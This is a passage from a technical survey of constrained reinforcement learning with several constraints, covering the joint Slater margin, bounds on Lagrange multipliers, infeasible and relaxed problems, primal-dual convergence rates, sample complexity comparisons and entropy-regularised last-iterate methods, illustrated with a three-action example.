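All four bounds have the same structure, and a bound on the sum of the multipliers is the most informative because the sum is never smaller than the Euclidean norm or the largest multiplier. In the three-action problem, the sum is 1.3, the Euclidean norm is about 0.94 and the largest multiplier is 0.8. Zeng and colleagues bound the sum in their proof but then keep only its largest term. This is convenient for defining a box of allowed multipliers, but it loses the bound on their total. With m constraints, the multipliers in a box with side U can add up to mU,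 so with ten constraints the algorithm searches a region where the total can be ten times the bound on the optimal total.

(The 2 in the bound of Zeng and colleagues is unnecessary for rewards between 0 and 1, since two values then differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). It turns out to be useful all the same. Their proof of the violation bound compares the iterates with multipliers twice as large as the box allows, and a projection onto the box may move the iterates further from such a point. Without the spare factor in the bound, multipliers at the edge of the box are large enough for the comparison, and the argument works.)

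### Finding the margin

To use these bounds, an algorithm needs ζ or a positive lower bound on it. With one constraint, finding ζ is ordinary reinforcement learning with u_1 as the reward. With several, it is a max-min problem. By the same convexity argument that gives the zero duality gap, for finite problems it can also be written as

ζ = the minimum over weights w of the maximum over π of the sum over i of w_i (V_i(π) − b_i)

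where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is a constrained problem without the reward, and it has the same game between a policy and a vector of weights. If the model is known and finite, a linear program solves it: maximise a number z over occupancy measures, subject to every slack being at least z.

Any single policy gives a lower bound on ζ, and any choice of weights gives an upper bound. In the three-action problem, the half-and-half policy gives a lower bound of 0.2. With weights of one half each, the combined utility is at most 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, so ζ is at most 0.2.

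Buckley and colleagues concede that ζ is hard to estimate in practice and leave that problem to future work. They note that any positive lower bound on ζ will do, although their sample bound gets worse as that number shrinks. Hong and Tewari assume that a valid margin is known. An engineer can get a lower bound from any policy already trusted to exceed all the thresholds, such as a cautious hand-written controller, as long as its slacks can be measured reliably.

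Chen and colleagues write that the Slater condition holds trivially for many practical problems. This seems right for problems like those they study, such as stocking several products within budget limits, where ordering nothing satisfies every limit. The claim is less convincing when meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. If a robot must patrol a distant area often and also spend much of its time near its charger, doing nothing satisfies at most one of the two requirements.

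### When the margin is zero or negative

One inequality describes what happens to the multipliers without a positive margin. Let w be the weights that attain the minimum in the second formula for ζ. Adding c times w to any multipliers λ, with c positive, adds at most cζ to the Lagrangian of every policy, so

D(λ + c w) ≤ D(λ) + c ζ

If ζ is zero, we can start from optimal multipliers and add any multiple of w without raising the dual function. The result is also optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. This happened at thresholds of 0.5. A finite feasible problem therefore has bounded optimal multipliers exactly when its joint margin is positive.

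If ζ is negative, no policy is feasible and the dual function falls without limit. Raise both thresholds in the three-action problem to 0.6. Each constraint alone still has a margin of 0.4, but together they require B and C at least 60% of the time each, and the joint margin is −0.1. The dual function is now

D(λ) = max(1, 0.5 + λ_1, 0.2 + λ_2) − 0.6 λ_1 − 0.6 λ_2

At λ = (0.5 + c, 0.8 + c) this equals 0.22 − 0.2c. It is 0.22 at c = 0, −1.78 at c = 10 and −19.78 at c = 100.

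A primal-dual method on this problem would increase the sum of its multipliers at every step until the sum reaches whatever cap the algorithm imposes. With step size η, each update adds η(0.6 − V_i(π)) to multiplier i. Because V_1(π) + V_2(π) is at most 1, the two additions total at least 0.2η.

Multipliers can stick at their cap because the problem is infeasible or because the cap is too low for a feasible problem. The dual function can prove infeasibility. It is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, so if it falls below the lowest reward that any policy can earn, no feasible policy exists. In the example, every policy earns at least 0.2, but the dual function is 0.18 at λ = (0.7, 1.0), so no policy can meet both thresholds.

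The weights w also help identify which constraints conflict. If the weighted slack of a group of constraints is negative for every policy, no policy can satisfy the whole group, and the proof does not use constraints with zero weight. For example, if two of ten constraints are incompatible and the minimising weights are concentrated on those two, the designer knows which thresholds to reconsider.

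### Bounded but not unique

A positive margin bounds the optimal multipliers but doesn't make them unique. Listing the first constraint of the three-action problem twice, with both copies at 0.3, leaves the margin at 0.2 and the best policy unchanged, but the original multiplier of 0.5 can now be split between the two copies in any proportion. The optimal multipliers range from (0.5, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0.5, 0.8) and always sum to 1.3.

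Overlap between constraints can be harder to spot than an exact copy. If we instead add the redundant requirement that the two utilities total at least 0.6, the optimal multipliers are (0.5 − c, 0.8 − c, c) for any c between 0 and 0.5.

When multipliers are not unique, they no longer give the rate at which the best reward changes with each threshold. Raising the threshold of one copy by a small amount δ lowers the best reward by 0.5δ, because the policy has to meet the stricter copy. Lowering it by δ leaves the best reward unchanged, because the other copy still applies. The two rates, 0.5 and 0, are the largest and smallest optimal values of that copy's multiplier. An engineer who used a multiplier of 0.25 from a training run to predict these changes would underestimate the loss from raising the threshold and expect a gain from lowering it that would not occur.

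None of the four multiplier bounds requires the optimal policy or multipliers to be unique. Zeng and colleagues state that theirs may not be, and the guarantees in all four papers concern averages or mixtures of the training policies. Unique optimal multipliers are needed to claim that the multipliers converge to one vector, or that each multiplier equals the rate at which the optimal return changes as its constraint is loosened. If they are not unique, a convergence proof has to measure the distance to the set of optimal multipliers.

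A standard sufficient condition for unique multipliers is that the gradients of all the binding constraints are linearly independent at the optimum. This is stronger than the Slater condition, which duplicated constraints can satisfy even though their gradients are equal. It also gets harder to satisfy as m grows, because there are more ways for one gradient to be a linear combination of the others. For parameterized policies, the local counterpart of the Slater condition is the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, under which one small change to the parameters improves every binding constraint. Some methods without learned multipliers need an extended version that also covers infeasible policies.

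### Loosening the thresholds

Hong and Tewari call the Slater condition mild because slightly loosening the thresholds of a feasible problem guarantees it. Lowering every threshold by 0.01 raises the margin ζ by exactly 0.01. But the general bound on the multipliers divides by ζ, so it may still be very large. In the three-action problem with thresholds of 0.5, lowering both to 0.49 makes (0.5, 0.8) the only optimal multipliers again. Their sum is 1.3, while the bound on the sum, assuming a reward difference of 1, is 100.

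Their argument also assumes the problem is known to be feasible. With several constraints, checking each one separately does not establish this, so the assumption is stronger than it sounds when m is large.

In the relaxed setting, where the returned policy may miss each threshold by ε, Buckley and colleagues' algorithm lowers every threshold by 3ε/8. Any feasible policy then has at least that much slack, so ζ need not be known. In the strict setting, the algorithm must instead raise the thresholds to leave room for estimation errors. It raises them by ε(1 − γ)ζ/20, using ζ to ensure that the stricter problem is still feasible.

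If the original thresholds are incompatible, a small loosening may not be enough. The smallest uniform loosening that makes the problem feasible is −ζ, which is 0.1 for the thresholds of 0.6. But a designer may not want to loosen every requirement equally. Resilient constrained reinforcement learning treats the loosening as part of the optimisation and attaches a price to it. With s_i for the amount by which threshold i drops and h(s) for the total price, one form of the problem is:

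maximise V_r(π) − h(s) over policies π and s_1, …, s_m ≥ 0, subject to V_i(π) ≥ b_i − s_i for every i

Loosening the thresholds by a large enough s makes any policy strictly feasible, so the Slater condition always holds. If the penalty h(s) is convex, the proof that the duality gap is zero still applies, with s as an additional variable. If the solution loosens a threshold, the multiplier of that constraint equals the rate at which h increases as the threshold is loosened further.

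Take the incompatible thresholds of 0.6 and a quadratic price, h(s) = (α/2)(s_1² + s_2²). The number α sets how expensive loosening is, and the multipliers are α s_1 and α s_2. The solutions are:

| α | Loosening of threshold 1 | Loosening of threshold 2 | Reward | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.398 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.115 | 0.355 | 0.85 and 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.0985 | 0.1015 | 0.350 | 9.85 and 10.15 |

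The constraints must be loosened by at least 0.2 in total for any policy to be feasible. At α = 5, the solution loosens them by 0.26 because the extra reward outweighs the added penalty. As α grows, the solution approaches the half-and-half policy, which misses each threshold by 0.1, and the multipliers grow roughly in proportion to α.

A quadratic penalty has a drawback for safety requirements because its slope is zero at s = 0, so it loosens every constraint that reduces reward, even when the original thresholds are compatible. With both thresholds at 0.3 and α = 5, the solution again lowers them by 0.10 and 0.16, even though some policy meets both.

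A linear penalty on loosening avoids this, because a feasible problem keeps its thresholds if the penalty per unit exceeds the corresponding optimal multiplier. With the incompatible thresholds, however, a linear penalty of 2 per unit puts the whole loosening of 0.2 on constraint 2, because loosening that threshold gains 0.8 in reward per unit, compared with 0.5 for the first. The policy then plays B 60% of the time and C 40%, for a reward of 0.38.

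Capping each multiplier at 2 produces the same solution, because a capped multiplier applies a fixed penalty to each unit of violation. An algorithm that restricts the multipliers to a box-shaped region therefore solves a relaxed problem when the constraints are incompatible, even if its designer did not intend this. A cap on the sum of the multipliers penalizes only the largest violation, and with any such cap above 1.3 the policy would miss both thresholds by 0.1. On an infeasible problem, the way the multipliers are capped can therefore determine which safety requirement the trained policy violates, though it may look like a technical detail of the proof.

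## Convergence with a vector of multipliers

A zero duality gap and a positive joint margin guarantee that suitable multipliers exist and are not too large, but an algorithm still has to find them while it trains the policy. With several constraints, the method of Ding and colleagues keeps its 1/√T rate, but the constant factor grows with m. How fast it grows depends on the update rule for the multipliers and on whether we measure the sum of the violations or the largest one.

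### One iteration

The natural policy gradient primal-dual method repeats three steps. It first forms the combined reward r + λ_1 u_1 + … + λ_m u_m from the current multipliers. It then shifts the policy π_t towards actions that do well under this reward:

π_{t+1}(a | s) is proportional to π_t(a | s) × exp(η_1 A_t(s, a)/(1 − γ))

The advantage A_t(s, a) is the extra combined reward the agent expects from taking action a once in state s and then following π_t, compared with following π_t throughout. Finally, the method moves each multiplier against the slack of its constraint and clips the result to an interval:

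λ_i ← λ_i − η_2 (V_i(π_t) − b_i), clipped to [0, U]

The numbers η_1 and η_2 are step sizes.

The exponential form comes from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. An ordinary policy gradient is tiny in states the policy rarely visits, and the natural gradient corrects for this. For ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities, Ding and colleagues prove a rate of only 1/T^(1/4), with a constant that grows with the numbers of states and actions.

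Going from one constraint to m changes very little. The advantage is linear in the reward, so a single policy update handles all the constraints. The agent has to estimate m utility values instead of one, but it can estimate all of them from the same simulated runs.

In the three-action problem, suppose the policy starts with probability 1/3 on each action and both multipliers start at 0. With the theorem's step size η_1 = 2 log 3, the update multiplies the three probabilities by factors in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1.55, which gives 0.66, 0.22 and 0.11. The multipliers stay at 0 because the starting policy slightly exceeds both thresholds of 0.3. In the next iteration, the policy falls short of the thresholds by 0.08 and 0.19. With η_2 = 0.2, the multipliers rise to 0.016 and 0.037, and the combined reward starts to favour B and C a little more.

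For m = 1, the main theorem bounds the average optimality gap by 7/((1 − γ)²√T) and the average violation by (2/ζ + 4ζ)/((1 − γ)²√T). If the violation bound kept the same form for several constraints, ζ would become the joint margin. In the earlier example with a separate useful action for each constraint and thresholds of 0.05, this margin falls from 0.95 with one constraint to 0.05 with ten. The factor 2/ζ + 4ζ then rises from 5.9 to 40.2, so guaranteeing the same average violation takes about 46 times as many iterations, even though the formula does not contain m explicitly.

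### From one combined error to the violations

The analysis of a primal-dual method ends with an inequality that combines the optimality gap and the constraint violations. These must then be bounded separately, because a negative gap can offset violations. Ding and colleagues do this for one constraint with a lemma that extends to m constraints as follows.

Write v_i = [b_i − V_i(π)]_+ for the violation of constraint i. Assume joint strict feasibility, and let C be at least twice the largest optimal multiplier. If

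V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π) + C (v_1 + … + v_m) ≤ δ

then

v_1 + … + v_m ≤ 2δ/C

The proof uses the concave perturbation function P from the duality argument. Lower each threshold by v_i, which means setting ξ_i = −v_i. The policy π meets these lower thresholds, so its reward is at most P(ξ). The tangent inequality at 0 then gives

V_r(π) ≤ P(ξ) ≤ V_r(π⋆) + λ_1⋆ v_1 + … + λ_m⋆ v_m

A policy can therefore gain at most λ_i⋆ in reward per unit of violation of constraint i. Write λ_max for the largest optimal multiplier. The total gain is at most λ_max times the summed violation, and substituting this into the assumption leaves

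(C − λ_max)(v_1 + … + v_m) ≤ δ

Since C is at least 2λ_max, the first factor is at least C/2, which proves the lemma.

(The published proof for m = 1 includes the claim that no policy earns more than π⋆. This is false for infeasible policies, such as always playing A. The proof does not need the claim, because π is feasible for the lowered threshold.)

The condition on C matters because, if C is too small, the combined error δ can be zero for a policy that violates the constraints. Always playing A has an optimality gap of −0.39 and a summed violation of 0.6. With C = 0.65, the gap and the violation weighted by C cancel, so δ = 0. With C = 1.6, twice the larger optimal multiplier, δ = 0.57 and the lemma limits the summed violation to about 0.71, which is consistent with the true value of 0.6.

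Buckley and colleagues prove a related lemma in which each multiplier ranges over [0, U]. The lemma bounds each violation by the combined error divided by U − λ_max. By the argument above, their assumption gives the same bound on the sum of the violations.

Capping each multiplier bounds the total violation across constraints, while capping the sum of the multipliers bounds the largest single violation, as in Hong and Tewari's result.

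### Where m enters

To see where m comes from, it helps to simplify the policy's side. In the algorithm of Buckley and colleagues, the policy π_t maximises the Lagrangian exactly for the current multipliers λ_t. Since π⋆ is feasible, this implies

V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) ≤ the sum over i of λ_{t,i} (V_i(π_t) − b_i)

Let π̄ be the mixture policy, which picks one of the T training policies at random and follows it. Averaging the inequality over t and comparing with any fixed multipliers λ gives

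V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄) + the sum over i of λ_i (b_i − V_i(π̄)) ≤ R(λ)/T

where R(λ) is the sum over t and i of (λ_{t,i} − λ_i)(V_i(π_t) − b_i). Online learning theory calls this quantity regret. It measures how much worse the changing multipliers did than λ would have done in hindsight. Setting λ to 0 bounds the optimality gap. Setting λ_i to U for every violated constraint and to 0 for the others produces exactly the left side of the lemma, with C = U.

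What remains is to bound the regret. For one multiplier in [0, U], gradient steps of size U(1 − γ)/√T have regret of at most U√T/(1 − γ). Each of the m multipliers can contribute this much, so the bound on the total is m times as large. The error is then proportional to m/√T, and the number of iterations needed for a fixed error is proportional to m². In full, Buckley and colleagues guarantee an error of at most ε in the reward and in every constraint after

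T = (4 m² U² / (ε² (1 − γ)²)) × (1 + 1/(U − λ_max)²)

iterations. Ten constraints need 100 times as many iterations as one if everything else stays fixed.

Other multiplier updates have a weaker dependence on m. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, introduced the one-constraint algorithm that Buckley and colleagues extend. They point out that multiplier updates other than gradient steps also work, as long as their regret grows more slowly than T.

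One alternative is to cap the sum of the multipliers at U and still use gradient steps. Every allowed vector is then within distance U of the starting point 0, instead of U√m, which removes a factor of √m from the regret. Another is the exponentiated gradient, which divides a total weight of U among the m constraints and one idle slot. Each iteration multiplies every constraint's share by the exponential of a step size times its shortfall, then rescales all the shares to sum to U. The standard regret bound for this update grows with m only as √log(m + 1).

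| Limit on the multipliers | Update | Regret bound divided by U√T/(1 − γ) | Square of this factor for m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at most U | Gradient | m | 100 |
| Sum at most U | Gradient | √m | 10 |
| Sum at most U | Exponentiated gradient | √(2 log(m + 1)) | 4.8 |

The number of iterations is proportional to the value in the last column. The same U works for all three rows because the bound from the joint margin limits the sum of the optimal multipliers.

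The first row, however, bounds the sum of the violations, while the other two bound the largest. With a bound on the largest, keeping the sum of ten violations below ε requires keeping the largest below ε/10, which takes 100 times as many iterations. The first row therefore needs the fewest iterations when the limit is on the sum. A designer who has set a separate limit for each safety requirement probably wants each to hold to within ε, and the exponentiated gradient is then the better choice in theory.

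Ding and colleagues update the policy by one step per iteration instead of solving the combined problem, so the policy also lags behind the changing reward. Each multiplier moves by at most η_2/(1 − γ) per iteration, so m multipliers can change the combined reward m times as much as one can. In an analysis like theirs, this adds a term proportional to m η_2 to the average error. With η_2 of order 1/√T, the gap and the summed violation are both of order m/√T. The guarantee therefore generalises, as they remark, but with a separate cap on each multiplier, the error grows by a factor of m, and reaching a given error takes m² times as many iterations.

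These guarantees cover the worst case and can be very loose. Suppose the policy in the three-action problem always plays the best action for the current multipliers, and the step size is 0.1. While the policy plays A, both multipliers rise by 0.03 per iteration. The policy first plays B in iteration 18 and C about ten iterations later, and the multipliers then stay near 0.5 and 0.8. Every change in a multiplier is 0.1 times a shortfall or surplus, so the average shortfall after T iterations is the final multiplier divided by 0.1T. After 1,000 iterations, the average shortfall is about 0.005 for the first constraint and 0.008 for the second. The average reward is about 0.619, slightly above the 0.61 that the constraints allow. With U = 10, the formula above requires about 16 million iterations to guarantee errors of at most 0.01.

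### Learning from samples

So far the algorithm could compute every value exactly, but in practice it has to learn the transition probabilities from data. Much of the theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the algorithm queries. The sample complexity is the number of queries needed for a given accuracy.

The algorithm of Buckley and colleagues works as follows:

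1. Query the simulator equally often for every state-action pair, and use the observed frequencies as an estimated model.
2. Add a small random number between 0 and ω to every reward.
3. Lower all the thresholds slightly in the relaxed setting, or raise them slightly in the strict setting.
4. For T iterations, find the best policy for the combined reward in the estimated model, take a gradient step on the multipliers, clip each one to [0, U] and round it to a grid with spacing ε_1.
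5. Return the mixture of the T policies.

All the queries happen in the first step. The later iterations only compute with the estimated model, so the factor of m² in T increases computing time but not the amount of data needed.

The random rewards and the rounding address a statistical difficulty that arises because the training policies depend on the same samples as the estimated model. Standard results limit how far a policy's value in this model can be from its true value, but they apply to policies fixed in advance. The random rewards make it very likely that one action in each state is better than all the others by a clear gap, and with such a gap the estimates stay accurate even for the training policies.

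The gap has to exist for every combined reward the algorithm might encounter. Rounding the multipliers to a grid makes the number of these rewards finite. With 1,000 grid points per multiplier, there are 1,000 possible combined rewards for one constraint and 10^30 for ten. The sample bound depends on the logarithm of this number, and the logarithm is proportional to the number of constraints, m.

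Let n be the number of state-action pairs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

m n / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples in the relaxed setting. Ten constraints need ten times as many samples as one.

### Why the relaxed setting needs no margin

The relaxed algorithm lowers every threshold by 3ε/8, so the optimal policy π⋆ of the original problem has at least that much slack on every constraint. If the estimated model's utility values for π⋆ are all within 3ε/16 of the true values, π⋆ still has a slack of at least 3ε/16 in the estimated model. It can therefore replace the strictly feasible policy in the multiplier bound, and the optimal multipliers sum to at most 16(1 + ω)/(3ε(1 − γ)), which depends on the required accuracy ε instead of the margin ζ.

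When ε is small, this bound is large, and so is the cap U that the algorithm derives from it. The number of iterations grows to the order of m²/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴). The number of samples hardly changes, because U appears in the sample bound only inside a logarithm. The three-action problem with thresholds of 0.5 has no margin, yet its relaxed bound is the same as with thresholds of 0.3.

### The cubic factor in the strict setting

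In the strict setting, the algorithm raises the thresholds by some amount Δ to absorb estimation errors. This lowers the best achievable reward by roughly Δ times the sum of the multipliers. That sum can be of order 1/(ζ(1 − γ)), so Δ has to be of order ε(1 − γ)ζ to keep the loss in reward to at most ε.

Strict feasibility requires more data because the utilities have to be accurate to within Δ instead of ε, and halving an estimation error takes four times as many samples. The sample bound therefore grows by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), whether there is one constraint or several.

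For m constraints, Buckley and colleagues obtain a strict bound of

m³ n / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

The number of samples in this bound grows as m³, so ten constraints need a thousand times as many samples as one with the same margin. One factor of m comes from the grid, as in the relaxed setting. The other two come from Δ, because the number of samples is proportional to 1/Δ² and the proof raises the thresholds by ε(1 − γ)ζ/(40m). The statement of the theorem gives a larger increase, ε(1 − γ)ζ/20, which does not depend on m.

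The proof needs this smaller Δ because it bounds the loss of reward by m times an upper bound on a single multiplier. This step looks avoidable, because the paper's lemma on the multipliers first shows that their sum is at most 2(1 + ω)/(ζ(1 − γ)) and only then weakens this to a bound on the largest one. If we keep the bound on the sum, Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ/40 is small enough for any m, and the rest of the proof gives a sample bound linear in m.

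Buckley and colleagues suspect that the cubic dependence is not optimal, but they attribute the extra m² to a different source, the logarithm of the number of grid points, which they say is later squared. In their appendix, however, this logarithm enters the sample bound only once, and the squared quantity is 1/Δ.

The smaller Δ also affects the number of iterations, which grows as m⁴ in the strict setting. Ten constraints would need 10,000 times as many iterations as one, and keeping the bound on the sum would reduce this to 100. (The theorem gives an iteration count proportional to 1/ζ², while its proof arrives at 1/ζ⁴. The proof's version follows from the general formula, because U contributes one factor of 1/ζ² and the required accuracy another.)

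### Other sample bounds

The table compares this result with three others. S is the number of states, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors other than log m.

| Source | Constraints | Relaxed setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | 1 | n/((1 − γ)³ε²) | n/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | m | S n H³ log m/ε² | none |
| Bai and colleagues | m | m n/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | m n/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
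| Buckley and colleagues | m | m n/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³ n/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

The second row comes from *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020), which studies episodes of fixed length H without discounting, so its dependence on the horizon is not directly comparable. Its algorithm builds a range of plausible models around the observed frequencies. It then solves one large linear program, without multipliers, for the best policy and model together, subject to all the constraints. The problem has to be feasible, but no policy has to satisfy the constraints with a margin.

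The analysis controls the estimation error for all policies simultaneously, so the reward and each of the m utilities need only one guarantee apiece. Requiring all m + 1 guarantees to hold together makes the bound grow only logarithmically with m. With 100 states, ten actions, episodes of 20 steps and a failure probability of 5%, going from one constraint to ten raises the bound by about 8%.

Covering all policies at once also adds a factor of S. For unconstrained problems, sharper proofs avoid this factor by using the recursive equation that characterises an optimal policy, but constrained problems have no such equation. Buckley and colleagues recover the better dependence on S because each of their training policies solves an unconstrained problem. Their approach adds a factor of m instead, which is usually smaller than S because people tend to write constraints by hand. The logarithmic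 bound becomes more useful when there are about as many constraints as states, as there might be in a power grid with a limit on every line. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues had such systems in mind, although each of their experiments has only one constraint.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) update the occupancy measure and the multipliers without first building a model. Their algorithm makes one simulator query per iteration, so the number of samples equals the number of iterations. Like the method in the middle row of the regret table, it caps the sum of the multipliers and takes gradient steps, and its error bound likewise grows as √m. It also raises the thresholds to avoid violations, and the number of samples it needs still grows only linearly in m.

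That guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it holds in expectation over the randomness of training, so an individual run can still return a policy that violates a constraint. The guarantee of Buckley and colleagues covers the single returned mixture with high probability.

(Bai and colleagues multiply all values by 1 − γ. Converting ε and ζ to ordinary discounted totals turns their (1 − γ)² into (1 − γ)⁶ in both settings, as in the table. Vaswani and colleagues print a fourth power for the relaxed setting, which seems to leave out the conversion of ζ.)

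Bai and colleagues also tested their algorithm with two constraints, on a queue with room for five customers. The agent chooses how fast to serve customers and how fast to admit them, and each choice has its own constraint. Over 200 runs of 100,000 iterations, the average constraint values ended above their thresholds when the algorithm raised the thresholds during training, and the reward was similar to the reward without this safeguard. The problem has only six states, so the experiment confirms that the method works with m = 2 but does not test how much more data or computation it needs as m grows.

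All four results in the table rely on a simulator that can start from any state. Ding and colleagues also analyse versions of their method that learn from complete simulated runs. These versions need on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs for one constraint, down from 1/ε⁶ in their 2020 paper.

More recent papers extend the sample bounds to other settings:

- Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, replace discounted totals with long-run averages. Under a condition on the variance of returns, their relaxed bound is n/ε² times the sum of two time scales, one for how long a policy takes to settle down and one for how much the starting state matters. The strict bound has an additional factor of 1/ζ².
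- *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) drops the simulator and lets the agent learn from episodes of H steps. It needs n H³/ε² samples in the relaxed setting and n H⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one, the same as the one-constraint bounds of Vaswani and colleagues with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).
- *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) treats problems with linear structure and has a single constraint reward in its notation.

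The bounds in the first two papers do not contain m, so they give no information about what additional constraints cost.

Vaswani and colleagues note in passing that if the agent also has to learn the reward and K constraint functions from samples, the bound grows only by a factor of log(K + 1). This factor accounts for learning those functions but not for the larger grid of multipliers, which produces the linear factor in the extension by Buckley and colleagues.

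That extension also has no counterpart to the single-constraint method for estimating ζ. With one constraint, Vaswani and colleagues can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 using about n/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional queries, so the algorithm does not need ζ as an input.

### Which costs are unavoidable

An upper bound shows that some algorithm succeeds with a given number of samples. Proving that no algorithm can succeed with fewer requires a lower bound.

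For one constraint, Vaswani and colleagues have matching lower bounds in both settings. Their relaxed upper bound equals the known lower bound for problems without constraints, so allowing a small violation makes a constrained problem about as easy as an unconstrained one. In the strict setting, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of n/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case. The proof constructs n + 1 almost identical problems, all but one of which differ from a reference problem only in the probability of staying in one state after one particular action. An algorithm has to detect this difference, because an error of about ε(1 − γ)ζ in a utility can make the optimal policy look infeasible and reduce the reward by ε.

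These lower bounds also apply to m constraints, because adding m − 1 constraints that every policy satisfies with plenty of slack changes neither the solution nor the margin. But this argument gives the same lower bound for every m. In the relaxed setting, the number of samples needed for m constraints therefore lies between the number needed for one constraint and m times that number. In the strict setting, the published upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of m³, or m if the proof keeps the bound on the sum of the multipliers. None of the papers in the table proves that a larger m requires more samples when the margin stays the same.

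The dependence on the margin is different, because the strict lower bound contains 1/ζ². Adding constraints can shrink ζ, and problems with a small margin can be hard. In the example with thresholds of 0.05, going from one constraint to ten raises 1/ζ² by a factor of 361. That example is easy to learn because the agent makes only one decision, but the worst problems with the same margins would need about 361 times as many samples under any algorithm. For strict guarantees, the margin that the constraints jointly leave can therefore matter more than the number of constraints.

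## Getting one usable policy instead of a mixture

The guarantees for primal-dual methods so far apply to a mixture of the training policies. A mixture can meet every threshold even if each policy in it violates at least one, and this happens more easily with several constraints than with one. A last-iterate guarantee instead applies to the single policy the algorithm ends with.

### Feasible on average, infeasible every time

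In the three-action problem, suppose the algorithm plays the best action for the current multipliers in each iteration. Once the multipliers are near 0.5 and 0.8, it plays A in about 40% of iterations, and B and C in about 30% each. This meets both thresholds on average. But none of the training policies is feasible on its own, because always playing A misses both thresholds, and always playing B or always playing C misses one. With constraint 1 alone, the 30% of policies that play B would be feasible. With ten constraints that each need a different action, every policy that always plays one action misses at least nine.

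More accurate multipliers do not help, because all three actions tie at exactly (0.5, 0.8) and almost any small change makes a single action best. The policy therefore keeps jumping between the actions, however small the steps.

In a problem with one decision, drawing a new policy each time is the same as playing A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A mixture can behave differently from a single policy when each drawn policy controls a long run. For example, the patrolling agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues must spend a third of its time in each of two monitored regions. A mixture could consist of one policy that leaves the monitored regions whenever possible, one that stays in the first and one that stays in the second. Its averages can meet both requirements, but every long run misses at least one. The single policy that picks between the agent's two available moves with equal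 probability spends about a third of almost every long run in each region.

Lu and colleagues point out that a mixture also requires storing every policy from training. In the worst-case calculation for the three-action problem, that would be about 16 million policies.

For a small, known model, we can average the visit frequencies of the training policies and convert the average into one policy, as in the earlier machine example. With neural networks this is impractical, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

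### Entropy breaks the tie

The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds τ times the discounted entropy to the reward, where the temperature τ is a small positive number. For any fixed multipliers, exactly one policy is then optimal. In a problem with one decision, this is the softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(combined reward/τ).

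At a temperature of 0.1, the constraints still require probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for A, B and C. The softmax policy produces these if the combined reward of A exceeds that of each of B and C by 0.1 × log(4/3), or about 0.029. The optimal multipliers are therefore about (0.471, 0.771), and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is the only policy that maximises the regularised Lagrangian at those multipliers.

The result is exactly optimal here because the two constraints fully determine the policy. In general, entropy regularisation reduces the reward somewhat. With constraint 1 alone and a temperature of 1, the regularised solution plays C about 22% of the time, although C does not help with that constraint, and the reward falls from 0.85 to 0.68. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is only 0.0002. Since the loss can reach τ log(number of actions)/(1 − γ), the temperature has to shrink with the error ε the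 designer will accept.

A lower temperature makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the multipliers. If λ_1 is 0.01 too high, utility 2 misses its threshold by 0.009 at a temperature of 0.1 and by 0.102 at a temperature of 0.01.

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, quantify this sensitivity. The gradient of the regularised dual function is the vector of slacks V_i(π_λ) − b_i, where π_λ is the best policy for the multipliers λ. They prove that the function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant times the change in the multipliers, and that this constant grows in proportion to m/τ. They also prove that if the dual function at λ is within δ of its minimum, then the optimality gap of π_λ and each of its constraint violations are at most of order √δ.

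### Why one constraint is easier

With one constraint, we can search an interval for the multiplier λ, and one test shows which way to move. If the constraint value of the best policy for λ is above the threshold, λ is too high or just right. If it is below the threshold, λ is too low.

With constraint 1 alone and a temperature of 0.1, the search starts with λ between 0 and 1.4. At λ = 0.7 the policy plays B 88% of the time, so λ is too high. At λ = 0.35 it plays B 18% of the time, so the right λ lies between 0.35 and 0.7. Each test halves the interval, and ten tests shrink it by a factor of about a thousand.

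Ying and colleagues use this bisection for a single constraint. Each test requires training a policy for a fixed multiplier, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) natural policy gradient updates with entropy regularisation. The total is of order log²(1/ε) updates, although Lu and colleagues omit the square when they list this result. Optimisation researchers call such convergence linear because the number of correct digits in the multiplier grows in proportion to the number of tests.

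For several constraints, Ying and colleagues use gradient descent with momentum on the dual function. After T steps, the dual error is of order 1/(τT²). The policy's error is of the order of the square root of the dual error times 1/√τ, which gives 1/(τT). With τ proportional to ε, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² updates. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 updates, compared with 21 for one constraint.

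Testing each multiplier separately does not work with two constraints. At λ = (0.5, 1.0) and a temperature of 0.1, the policy plays B only 11% of the time because λ_2 is too high, which shifts probability from B to C. Testing λ_1 alone would suggest raising it, even though it is already above its optimal value of 0.471.

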